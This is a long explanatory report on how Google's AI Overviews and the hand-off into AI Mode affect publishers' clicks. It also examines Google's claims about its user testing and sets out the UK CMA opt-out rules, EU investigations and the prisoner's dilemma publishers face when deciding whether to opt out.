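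Search Engine Roundtable had a click-through rate of 0.7 percent in AI features and 0.4 percent in Search overall, which Schwartz called "really bad". When he polled his followers, somewhat more of them had a lower rate in AI features than a higher one. That is close to Google's figure of half, though people who answer an SEO writer's poll aren't typical site owners. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports a result that looks much worse for Google. It doesn't contradict the claim either, because ten sites can have a low combined rate even if several of them do better in AI features.

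Wilson-Beales examined the figures from a publisher's point of view on the day they came out. AI impressions in Search had risen between the two periods on every site he checked, and click-through rates had fallen on most of them. AI features brought the typical site a noticeable minority of its clicks. Their click-through rate was usually lower than the site's overall rate, so Google's claim wasn't true of most of his sites. He didn't say Google was wrong, and he warned that his sites weren't a fair sample of the web. One consultant can check only a few sites, and his are probably mostly publishers, while Google's half includes shops, forums and everything else.

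The lower click-through rates may only mean that impressions grew faster than clicks, as in Seer Interactive's figures. Google has expanded some summaries automatically since August, which may be part of the cause. This shows source links to people who would not have tapped "Show more" and who are probably less interested in the links.

His "noticeable minority" fits Google's own figures. Nick Fox, Google's head of search, said in a July post that AI features send billions of clicks a week and Search as a whole sends billions a day, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). He is unlikely to have used a weekly figure for one and a daily figure for the other if AI features supplied most of the clicks.

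Wilson-Beales found a wider gap in Discover, where AI features accounted for a large share of impressions but a much smaller share of clicks for most of the publishers' sites. He thought people might be learning enough from the AI text to move on, or Google might be adding it to stories that few people would have opened anyway. On two sites, he found that recent articles had a higher AI click-through rate than older ones, but the same was true of their ordinary search results, so the pattern may have little to do with AI.

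### One site that opted out

A month before Google released the click figures, Cyrus Shepard, who writes an SEO newsletter, estimated them for his own website in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (2026). He used Google's opt-out control to remove the site from AI answers for 28 days, sometime between the control's worldwide release in August and late October, when he first posted the results.

Shepard's site had been getting 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, about a tenth of its total. Within an hour of opting out, it was getting none. Shepard told Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate*, that Google kept showing AI Overviews for the same searches but without links to his site. Search Console gave only total clicks at the time, so he estimated how many clicks the AI links had brought by comparing the totals with and without them.

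He estimated that the AI links had a click-through rate of 0.9 percent (range 0.7 to 1.1), compared with about 0.4 percent for the site overall. The AI links therefore supplied about 21 percent of the clicks from a tenth of the impressions. Given his range for the rate, that share could be anywhere from about 16 to 26 percent.

Shepard also found that the site's ordinary links got about 2.3 percent more clicks while the site appeared in AI answers. He calls this a halo effect and found it was strongest for the pages that appeared most often in AI answers. People who see a site's name twice on a page may trust it more. Including the halo effect, he credits AI search with 23 percent of his clicks.

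These percentages are based on very few readers. At 0.9 percent, 500 to 1,000 impressions a day bring about 5 to 9 clicks. The halo comes to less than one click a day, or perhaps 10 to 20 over the 28 days, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. The split between the two effects also depends on Shepard's statistical analysis, because a fall in total clicks doesn't show which links people stopped using.

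The main estimate is harder to attribute to chance, but other things changed on the site during the experiment. New posts and searches for the brand improved its average position, while the pages with the most AI visibility fell in position and then recovered when he opted back in. If those pages really ranked lower in the ordinary results, that would explain some of the lost clicks without a halo effect. Google says the control does not affect ranking, so the drop may only reflect how Search Console records positions.

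Shepard tells readers not to assume that his numbers apply to their sites, and adds that he had worked to get his own site cited in AI answers. A site that Google rarely cites would have much less to lose.

### Clicks received and clicks lost

Shepard's 21 percent figure measures the effect of being cited in AI Overviews. It doesn't prove that AI search increased his traffic by a fifth, because the Overviews were there throughout and he didn't measure what would have happened if Google had shown none.

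Suppose a gardening page used to get 50 clicks from 1,000 searches. Google then adds an AI Overview that cites the page. Eight people click the link in the Overview and 22 click the ordinary search result. If the owner opts out, the Overview stays but loses its link to the page, and three of the eight click the ordinary result instead.

| The same 1,000 searches | Clicks on the source link | Clicks on the ordinary link | Total |
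|---|---|---|---|
| No AI Overview | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| AI Overview that cites the page | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| AI Overview after the owner opts out | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Search Console now shows the owner the eight clicks. The page has lost 20 readers, though the clicks alone look like a gain. The owner also can't tell from them that opting out would lose the page five clicks. Wilson-Beales likewise describes AI clicks as the traffic "exposed" by an opt-out rather than the traffic a site would lose.

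The owner can see what happens after opting out by trying it, as Shepard did. But no setting in Search Console removes the AI Overview, so the owner never sees the 50 clicks in the first row. A figure from before the summaries appeared is a poor substitute, because the page's ranking and the number of people searching will have changed since. Agarwal and Sen could estimate the loss because they hid the summaries from some searchers at random, and in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, Radsch (2026) urges regulators to use their results for this reason. Testing the January forecasts in the same way would mean giving some phone users the old "Show more" button and others the new one, which so far only Google has been able to do.

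## What does Google's claim about user testing show?

Google tested the new "Show more" button alongside the old one for weeks before the launch, and it says searchers liked the result. It has published no data from those tests. Its public claim consists of two sentences, one from January and one from August about a different design.

### Two claims in one sentence

In Google's January announcement, Robby Stein wrote that people in its tests "prefer an experience that flows naturally into a conversation", and that Search becomes "more helpful" when people can ask a follow-up without explaining their first question again. The first claim is about what people like, and the second is about how well Search works for them. The first can be true without the second, since people may like a tool that gives them worse answers.

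Stein also didn't say what people had compared the new design with. They may well have preferred the new box to the old design, which made them find a shortcut at the end of a summary to ask AI Mode about it. They may also have preferred it to the October version, which skipped the rest of the summary. But publishers couldn't tell from either result whether people would rather have the overlay than a summary that expands on the results page.

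In August, when some summaries began to open at full length without a tap, Google told Search Engine Roundtable that users "find Search more helpful and engage deeper in follow-up exploration". Google didn't mention preference this time. Its statement was about automatic expansion, which at that point seems to have happened mainly on computers, so it doesn't describe a second test of the January button.

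| | January: the hand-off on phones | August: automatic expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Some phone users worldwide, number not given | Not given |
| What Google compared it with | Not given | Not given |
| How long the test ran | Not given, though the announced test began eight weeks before the launch | Not given |
| How Google measured the benefit | Not given | Not given, apart from "deeper" exploration |
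| Effect on clicks to outside websites | Not given | Not given |

Stein described what Google wanted to build when he announced the test in December, saying people shouldn't have to think about where or how to ask a question, according to Search Engine Journal. He has also said that Google noticed people adding "AI" to their searches, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Personalizing Some AI Overviews & AI Mode Answers* reported. That suggests some people want AI answers, but it isn't evidence for one button design over another.

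### How a company tests a button

The usual method is a randomised experiment, which companies call an A/B test. Google might randomly split two million phone users into two equal groups and give one the old button and the other the new one. The groups should otherwise be alike, so if they behave differently, the button is the likely reason.

Each person in such a test sees only one design, so Google would have to infer a preference from what people did. Stein's sentence could also describe a test in which Google showed both designs to a smaller group and asked which they liked, and "prefer" would then be the right word.

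A short account of a test can still give readers enough detail to interpret the result themselves. *AGR* (2026), a paper on a new method of finding search results, describes its live test in one paragraph and a small table. The researchers compared two groups, each with 10 percent of users. For a week, both groups used the existing system, to check that they didn't already differ. For another week, one group used the new system. The share of searches that people reworded fell by 0.69 percent, with a margin of error from 0.20 to 1.13.

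Search companies can also ask users how satisfied they are. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from a pop-up form that a search engine had placed under its AI summaries. About 5,400 people rated 6,589 summaries on a five-point scale, and those with a clear opinion could give a reason. People who fill in pop-up forms may not be typical users, but a company could still compare two designs fairly reliably by randomly assigning users to them, as long as the new design didn't change who answered.

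Clicks alone are a poor measure of whether a search went well. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes how trained judges watched recordings of search sessions for Microsoft and decided whether people got what they came for. They judged that 53.2 percent of the searches without a click had succeeded and 6.5 percent of those with a click had failed. The sample deliberately included a larger share of difficult sessions, so these aren't the rates for all searches. Still, they are a reason for publishers not to assume that every lost click means a disappointed searcher, and for Google not to assume that a search without a click succeeded.

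Microsoft then trained a model to make the same judgement from signs such as scrolling, time on the page and rewording of searches. Hwang and colleagues used 12 past experiments to compare this measure with how often people came back to search. For changes to the ranking or presentation of results, the two measures agreed in six of seven cases. For other changes, they agreed in only one of five, and in one case they gave opposite results.

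The team doesn't use the measure when a new design interferes with the signs it depends on, and the overlay could easily do that. Under the old design, a person scrolling down from the summary might have been heading for the ordinary results, but in the overlay they can only be reading the AI Overview. Google's engineers surely know about this problem, but outsiders can't tell how they dealt with it, or whether their idea of "more helpful" depended on such signs at all.

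### What does a follow-up question mean?

Suppose the AI Overview about lawn weeds recommends a weedkiller, and the searcher types "Is it safe for dogs?" into the box. The searcher may have found the summary useful and wanted to know more, or the summary may have left out something it should have mentioned. The searcher may also have wondered about dogs regardless of the summary, and used the box because it was convenient. Google gets one more follow-up question in each case, and "deeper" exploration could describe any of them.

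Wang and colleagues describe the same difficulty with clicks. In ordinary search, someone who spends more than 30 seconds on a page has probably found it useful, so search engines count a long visit as a good sign. After an AI summary, a long visit could mean that the summary left something out or made the person curious about a related subject.

*AGR* treats fewer reworded searches as a sign of satisfaction, while Google treats more follow-up questions as one. Both can be right, because a follow-up isn't always a rewording. "Is it safe for dogs?" builds on the answer, whereas "no, I meant moss" corrects it. Google could read a sample of the questions and report how many were of each kind.

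Google could also report the total number of questions each person asked, counting both new searches and follow-ups. If people with the new button asked more follow-ups but ran correspondingly fewer new searches, the button would mostly have moved their questions into AI Mode, as EMARKETER feared. If the total rose and people also came back more often over the next few weeks, Google's case would be much stronger.

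Google has commercial reasons to want more questions of every kind. Its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said in October 2025 that AI features were increasing searches, including commercial ones, and "creating more opportunities for monetization", according to PPC Land (2026). Google also considers engagement when deciding which features to keep. Search Engine Land reported after an interview with Stein that Google may stop showing AI Overviews for kinds of search where people don't interact with them.

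### The case for Google

Google's claim is plausible even without the data. The hand-off saves people some typing when they have a second question, and typing is slow on a phone, so they very likely appreciate it.

Google's policy of withdrawing summaries that people ignore also supports its claim, because the company would probably have dropped a button that people avoided. Google launched a milder design than the one it tried in October, which suggests that the tests, or the complaints about them, had some influence on the design.

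AI Mode has grown quickly. PPC Land reports that it had 75 million daily users in October 2025. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Sundar Pichai (2026), chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, said it had more than a billion monthly users by July. Daily and monthly figures can't be compared directly, but nobody disputes that many more people now use AI Mode.

Older usage figures are more informative. About a week after the January launch, Pichai said on the *Q4 earnings call* that daily AI Mode queries per user in the United States had doubled since the feature began, and that a "significant portion" of queries led to a follow-up. Nearly all of that use came before the new button, when most people had to go to AI Mode deliberately. They came back and asked more, which is reasonable evidence that they liked it. Growth since January is harder to interpret because Google has put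 the question box in front of far more people.

In the same remarks, Pichai said the new features were "proving to be more helpful" and supported this with figures about use. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, did much the same in April, saying that people "love" AI Mode and AI Overviews and were coming back to Search more. According to Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, by October he was reporting the fastest annual growth in searches for five years and crediting the AI features.

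Happier searchers might well search more, but events such as the football World Cup also raise the total. Pichai said in July that use of Search reached a record during the tournament. Follow-up questions may raise the total too. Search Console treats each one as a new query, and if Google's totals do the same, a person who needs three short questions to get one answer adds three searches.

Stein's claim is about people in general, so it could be true even if some searchers are worse off, such as those who never wanted to ask a follow-up question. Google could show how large this group is by publishing how often people close the overlay without typing. Nobody has to use the box, though, and many searchers will hardly notice the extra tap it takes to close the overlay.

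### Experiments on chat and ordinary search

Outside researchers have compared conversational search with ordinary search, and their results on satisfaction mostly support Google. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarises several of these experiments. In one, by Liang and colleagues, people used both Bing Chat and Bing's ordinary search across 24 tasks. They were more satisfied with the chat on every task, and it took them less time and fewer clicks. They also felt more successful with it, although they did no better.

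Kaiser and colleagues asked people to pick the best of several options using either Google or ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users did just as well while visiting fewer outside websites, a result that both Google and publishers could cite in their favor. In a third experiment, by Si and colleagues, people checked claims faster with a chatbot than by reading Wikipedia passages, with similar accuracy.

Searching by conversation therefore seems to save effort without making people much more or less accurate. These experiments support Stein's claim if by "more helpful" he meant that searching becomes easier, but not if he meant that people end up better informed.

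In a 2023 experiment, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, people who used a language model did well on speed and accuracy together. But their accuracy varied more than that of people who used traditional search, mostly because of one question that the researchers had designed to be difficult. Models have improved a lot since then, so that error is outdated. Still, a searcher who gets a quick, fluent and wrong answer may give the tool a high rating, so a test of helpfulness has to check whether the answers are correct as well as ask people how they feel.

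The main contrary evidence comes from Agarwal and Sen, whose participants were less satisfied when a browser extension sent every search to AI Mode. They had no choice, and many everyday searches, such as looking for a bank's login page, don't need a conversation. Researchers set the tasks in the other experiments, and those tasks probably suited conversation better than everyday searches do.

The hand-off falls between the two. Searchers start on a results page and enter AI Mode only if they have more to ask, which is when a conversation is most likely to help. That makes Stein's claim about preference easier to believe, but none of these experiments compared a summary that leads into a chat with one that only expands.

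### Could searchers prefer the design and still lose from it?

Schwartz answered sarcastically in January that Google had tested the design with searchers and so needn't care about websites. His criticism would have some merit even if Google published a flawless test showing that most people preferred the new design, because a test of searchers' preferences doesn't measure what publishers lose.

The loss of website visits doesn't necessarily outweigh the benefit. Agarwal and Sen point out that fewer visits may be a gain in efficiency if AI summaries make information much easier to get. Someone who has already learned what they needed gains nothing from having to click. Their survey found no such benefit from AI Overviews, but it didn't test the hand-off to AI Mode.

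The more serious objection is that searchers themselves may be worse off in a few years. Suppose a gardening site pays someone to test which weedkillers are safe around pets. Google's AI answers repeat the findings, so most readers save half a minute and never visit. Each reader's choice is sensible, and one lost visit costs the site almost nothing, but together the lost visits would have paid for the testing. After two years the site stops testing, and the AI answer to "Is it safe for dogs?" now relies on what manufacturers say about their own products. Economists call this an externality, because the harm falls on people other than the one who made the choice.

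An A/B test of the button could not detect this loss, however long it ran, because both groups search the same web. When the gardening site stops its tests, people with the old button and people with the new one both get the worse answer.

So far the argument rests more on reasoning than on data. Agarwal and Sen warn that AI answers could undermine the incentive to produce the information those answers depend on. They add that source links within AI Overviews brought only about 8 percent of clicks in their data, so citations replace few of the lost visits. But their experiment followed searchers for two weeks and didn't look at what publishers wrote or stopped writing.

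Individual cases are alarming but weak evidence. PPC Land mentions two travel writers, Dave Bouskill and Debra Corbeil, whose traffic fell by 90 percent after AI Overviews began to reproduce their knowledge of Canadian slang. Other changes may have contributed, and a site that has lost its readers may still be publishing. Zhang and colleagues found that Reddit users at first wrote more comments after AI Overviews arrived, so the supply of some content may even grow for a time.

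To make the case properly, researchers would have to follow publishers as well as searchers. They could count new articles and staff at sites that lost many visits to AI answers, and compare them with similar sites that lost few. France would be a useful comparison, since it wasn't on Google's list of countries with AI Overviews in June 2026. French publishers differ from German or Spanish ones in other ways, so researchers would need to check whether any gap in articles or staff appeared only after AI Overviews reached Germany and Spain.

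They would also need to know whether anyone misses the pages that disappear. Searchers wouldn't be harmed by losing most of the web's many nearly identical articles about lawn weeds, but they would be harmed by losing the only site that had tested the products. A simple count of pages wouldn't show this difference. New income could also make up for some lost visits, though Agarwal and Sen note that licence fees wouldn't replace the direct relationship with readers that leads to subscriptions.

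The hardest thing to measure is whether the AI answers get worse. Researchers could ask Google the same questions every year and have experts grade the answers. But the models improve from year to year, and a better model can write a better answer from worse sources, at least for a while. It would help to grade the sources separately by recording how many cited pages contain first-hand testing or reporting. Google could also do this for past years if it has kept its old answers and the pages they cited.

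## Can publishers keep their content out of the AI answers?

Website owners can now keep a site out of AI Overviews and AI Mode without giving up its place in Google's ordinary results. They couldn't when Google launched the hand-off in January 2026. Google released the opt-out control worldwide on 31 August, after the UK's competition regulator required it to offer one there. But Google still answers the same questions from other sites, so a publisher that opts out alone may lose more readers than it gains.

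### The tools before June 2026

*Consultation* (2026), by the UK regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes the three main settings publishers had in January. The table compares these settings with the new control.

| Setting | Site's link in ordinary results | Site's content in AI Overviews and AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Noindex | Disappears | Disappears |
| Nosnippet | Stays, but loses the text under it | Disappears |
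| Google-Extended | Stays | Stays |
| Opt-out control (from June 2026) | Stays | Disappears |

Noindex was no use to publishers that relied on Google for readers. Among 13 news publishers that gave the CMA their data, Google Search and Discover supplied 37 percent of online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined.

Google-Extended let publishers stop Google from using their sites to train future Gemini models or to answer questions in the Gemini app, Google's separate AI assistant. It had no effect on whether those sites appeared in AI Overviews or AI Mode.

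The CMA cited research that Google published in 2019 to show how much traffic publishers could lose by using nosnippet. In that research, showing less detail about publishers' pages cut traffic to them by 45 percent. Google was campaigning against an EU copyright law at the time, so it had a reason to stress the value of snippets, and the research predates AI answers. Still, Google would have difficulty telling publishers that losing their snippets would barely reduce their traffic, because its own research found otherwise.

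For example, a gardening page might get 30 clicks from 1,000 searches when an AI Overview cites it, and 25 after its owner uses the new control. If the owner had opted out with nosnippet instead, and clicks had fallen a further 45 percent from 25, the page would have got about 14.

### Two announcements on 28 January

On 28 January, the day after the hand-off launched, the CMA proposed making Google offer a proper opt-out. The timing looks like a coincidence. The CMA had been able to set rules for Google's search business since October 2025, when it gave the company "strategic market status", and its concerns were about how Google used publishers' content rather than the hand-off.

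Google responded the same day in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, saying it was "exploring updates" that would let sites opt out of its AI search features. It gave no date, and said any new control must be simple and not lead to a "fragmented or confusing experience" for searchers. The News/Media Alliance welcomed the announcement as a sign that Google was starting to listen.

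When Search Engine Roundtable polled its readers, about a third said they would block Google. But most of its readers work in SEO, and many don't decide whether a publisher blocks Google. Respondents also didn't have to act on their answers.

Two weeks later, Google seemed to lower expectations. PPC Land (2026) reported that Sulina Connal, who manages Google's partnerships with news and book publishers in Europe, told a London conference on 11 February that the new controls were a "huge engineering project" because AI is integral to how search works. Paul Bannister of Raptive pointed out on LinkedIn that Google was planning to spend enormous sums on chips and engineers while saying it struggled to build an opt-out.

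Google began testing the control sixteen weeks after Connal spoke. The work may still have been substantial, but it didn't justify a long delay. The CMA later treated Google's progress as a sign that the control was unlikely to be very burdensome.

### What the UK now requires

The CMA imposed its final rules on 3 June, in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Google must let publishers withhold their pages from training its AI models and from grounding, which means drawing on a page to write or check an answer. Google can't push a site down the ordinary results for opting out, or punish it in other countries for opting out in the UK.

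Google had until 3 December 2026, six months, to comply, according to the CMA's summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). It has until March 2027 to let publishers exclude single pages. The News/Media Alliance and the *Financial Times* had told the CMA that even six months was too long. The requirement also covers figures for impressions, clicks and click-through rates in AI features. Google added clicks and click-through rates to Search Console two days before the December deadline.

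The rules apply to AI answers that Google shows to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. They therefore protect an Ohio newspaper when someone searches from Leeds, but not from Cleveland. Google chose to offer the control elsewhere, and the CMA can't stop Google from withdrawing it there.

The protection has gaps in the UK too. Google doesn't have to remove content that it has already used to train a model. It can't get round an opt-out by, for example, paying another company to copy the site, but it can still use the site's text from an open-source dataset.

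Many publishers wanted Google to use a separate crawler for AI, so they could block it themselves instead of trusting Google to respect a setting. The CMA thought this would work about as well as better controls but cost more, and that someone would have to check what Google did with the pages either way.

The rules don't make Google pay for content. The UK's News Media Association called the rules a significant step towards a fairer digital economy, according to Steptoe's *The tiger awakes*. The Professional Publishers Association (PPA) also welcomed them but objected that publishers can't make separate choices about AI Overviews and AI Mode.

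### One choice for both features

The PPA's objection matters more because Google now sends follow-up questions from AI Overviews into AI Mode. A publisher might reasonably want a source link in an AI Overview, which appears on the results page, but not want its content used in the AI Mode conversation that follows, where people seem to click less. It can't opt out of one and stay in the other.

The PPA and DMG Media had warned the CMA that publishers might feel they had to appear in AI Overviews because these are so prominent, and that Google could then bundle other features with them.

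Google told the CMA that Search is an integrated product. When publishers asked for separate figures, it added that AI Overviews and AI Mode increasingly work as a "unified experience", because people can move between them while keeping the context of their question. Google was using the hand-off it had built between the two features as a reason not to report on them separately.

In May, by contrast, Google told journalists that AI Mode was not the default and that people choose to enter it. The two statements are compatible, since one is about how people get into AI Mode and the other is about what happens once they do. But publishers want to make the distinction Google made in public, between a summary on the results page and a conversation a searcher has chosen to start.

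The CMA accepted that separate controls could be effective. It decided against requiring them because more settings might make the choice too complicated and because it hadn't seen evidence that publishers needed them. Publishers would have struggled to provide that evidence because Google had never given them separate figures.

### How the control works

On 3 June, the day the CMA imposed its rules, Google began testing the control with some UK sites. Site owners in other countries started to see it in July. It has been available worldwide since 31 August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026).

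Google includes every site in its AI answers unless the owner opts out in the Search Console settings. A site that opts out loses its links in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, and Google stops using its pages to write those answers. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, the setting does not affect AI training. An owner who also wants to keep new articles out of training has to use Google-Extended.

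Site owners can't yet exclude a single page from the AI answers, but they can exclude a folder by registering it separately in Search Console. A gardening magazine that keeps all its product tests in one folder could withdraw them and leave in its basic advice on lawn weeds. A newspaper that keeps its exclusives in the same folders as its other stories will have to wait for the page-level control to withdraw only the exclusives.

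Google had argued against page-level controls, saying it would have to revisit pages constantly and searchers would get inconsistent results. The CMA found no evidence that the extra crawling would be needed and noted that Google already accepts page-level instructions for other purposes. It also expected page-level controls to help publishers bargain, since few are in a position to withdraw a whole site.

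### What a publisher gives up

A site that opts out loses its clicks from the AI answers, though some of those readers will use the ordinary link instead. Cyrus Shepard put clicks from the AI answers at about 21 percent of the total for his own site.

News publishers may also lose a place in Top Stories. NewzDash, which tracks publishers' visibility in search, looked at results for trending news that included a Top Stories carousel. In 15.5 percent of those results in the United States and 17.46 percent in the UK, Google had put the carousel inside the AI Overview instead of showing it separately as usual, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*.

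John Shehata, NewzDash's chief executive, thinks a publisher that opts out will probably disappear from those embedded carousels. That would be a serious loss, because breaking news is the traffic least at risk from AI answers. But Shehata is interpreting Google's rules, and NewzDash didn't publish its sample sizes. In December Wilson-Beales wrote that Google still hadn't confirmed that opting out has this effect.

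A publisher could test this by opting out for a few weeks, but a newspaper that did so during a big story might lose many readers.

### The problem of opting out alone

Google warns site owners that after they opt out, other sites' content will remain in the AI answers and "may appear similar to yours". For most pages it will, because Google can answer a question about lawn weeds, for example, without using any particular page.

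Suppose ten gardening sites are the sources for the AI Overview on lawn weeds, and each gets 30 clicks from 1,000 searches, 8 from its source link and 22 from its ordinary link. Suppose also that Google can't write the Overview without at least one of the ten, and that each site would get 50 clicks if the Overview disappeared. If nine sites leave, the last one becomes the only source. We assume it then gets half of the 80 clicks that the ten source links brought, as well as its usual 22.

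| | This site stays in | This site opts out |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine stay in | 30 clicks | 25 clicks |
| The other nine opt out | 62 clicks | 50 clicks |

The ten sites face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would get 50 clicks instead of 30 if they all left the Overview, but each does better by staying, whatever the others do. If only one site leaves, its clicks fall from 30 to 25. If the other nine have already left, the last site gets 62 clicks by staying and 50 by leaving. Staying also keeps the Overview in place, so the other nine get only 25 each.

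In reality, publishers are worse off, because far more than ten sites have written about lawn weeds. Some belong to companies, such as weedkiller manufacturers, that would be happy to appear in an AI answer even if nobody clicked. The model has also learned a good deal about weeds in training, and opting out later doesn't undo that.

Partly because of this problem, the CMA decided that the rules should protect foreign publishers as well as British ones. It wrote that a site that opted out might otherwise lose traffic to rivals that couldn't opt out. Those rivals now can, but they have little reason to.

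A publisher with unique content is in a stronger position. If only one site has tested which weedkillers are safe around pets, the AI answer gets worse if that site withdraws its content. Even then, Google can use other sites that repeat the findings, as it did with Press Gazette's investigation into fake experts.

### Is the threat to leave worth anything?

The CMA hopes that the right to opt out will help publishers negotiate payment from Google, and VideoWeek (2026) reported that publishers hope so too. The rules can therefore succeed even if few or no publishers opt out, provided that opting out would hurt Google.

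A publisher that threatens to leave probably has bargaining power if it is large or hard to replace, but a gardening blog has much less. Google had already begun paying some large or hard-to-replace publishers before the control existed. The *Financial Times* announced a deal with Google at the same February conference where Connal spoke, and *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* had similar deals.

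Spencer Cohen, a researcher at Oxford, and Todd Davies, a competition-law researcher at University College London who used to work at Google, argued before the final decision that an opt-out would be ineffective. They told the CMA that EU copyright law had already given publishers the right to refuse or ask for a fee, but that Google's greater bargaining power had undermined that right. They proposed mandatory licensing instead. That would avoid the prisoner's dilemma, because sites would no longer have to opt out to be paid, but someone would have to set the price.

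Rahul Jain argued that opting out takes publishers away from where people are looking. His company, Noble, sells help with appearing in AI answers, so he has a commercial reason to say this, but the table above suggests he is right for a single ordinary site.

The CMA responded to such doubts by promising to monitor whether publishers get paid and, if necessary, to bring forward work on a "fair exchange of value". Google must also tell the CMA how many publishers use the controls, which will be better evidence than a poll.

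### Does any rule cover the hand-off itself?

No regulator seems to have adopted a rule about how Google moves people from an AI Overview into AI Mode. The opt-out rules govern whose content Google may use in an answer, but not where Google puts the answer, what the "Show more" button does or whether a screen may cover the ordinary results.

The UK requirement comes closest in its section on attribution, which says Google must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, and must give searchers a clear way to reach them. The overlay probably meets that standard because it contains the AI Overview's source links. A lasting failure to show links, like the February bug if Google hadn't fixed it, would be a more likely breach. The rule doesn't help sites in the ordinary results underneath, because the answer doesn't use them.

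Publishers had asked for more, including a requirement that links be "prominent". The CMA declined to prescribe a design because people can legitimately disagree about the best one and detailed rules might make Search worse for users. It noted Google's announcements of 19 May, the day Google extended the AI Mode hand-off to computers, and said it would monitor the changes.

The European Commission has been investigating Google's use of publishers' content since December 2025. It is examining whether Google pays publishers fairly and whether they can refuse this use without losing access to Search, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Formal investigation and alleged anti-competitive practices*. In October 2026 five French publishers' groups filed a complaint that adds evidence from France, where Google launched AI Overviews on 22 July. Fines can reach 10 percent of Google's worldwide annual revenue,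 as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*.

Over the summer the Commission also sent publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out, with answers due by 28 August. It included questions about Google combining AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*. These questions are the closest any of the proceedings has come to addressing the hand-off. They don't amount to a finding, though, and the Commission may only want to know whether publishers need separate controls.

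The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, might seem a better fit because it forbids Google to favour its own services in search rankings. On 23 July the Commission ruled in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google had broken this rule with services including shopping comparison, flights, trains and hotels. To use the rule against the hand-off, the Commission would probably have to show that AI Mode is a distinct service and not part of Search. Google's argument that the two AI features are a unified experience would help Google here too.

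Penske's US lawsuit challenges the requirement that publishers let Google use their pages in AI answers in order to stay in its search results. If Penske wins, Google may have to change the terms on which it uses publishers' pages, but it could still send follow-up questions to AI Mode.
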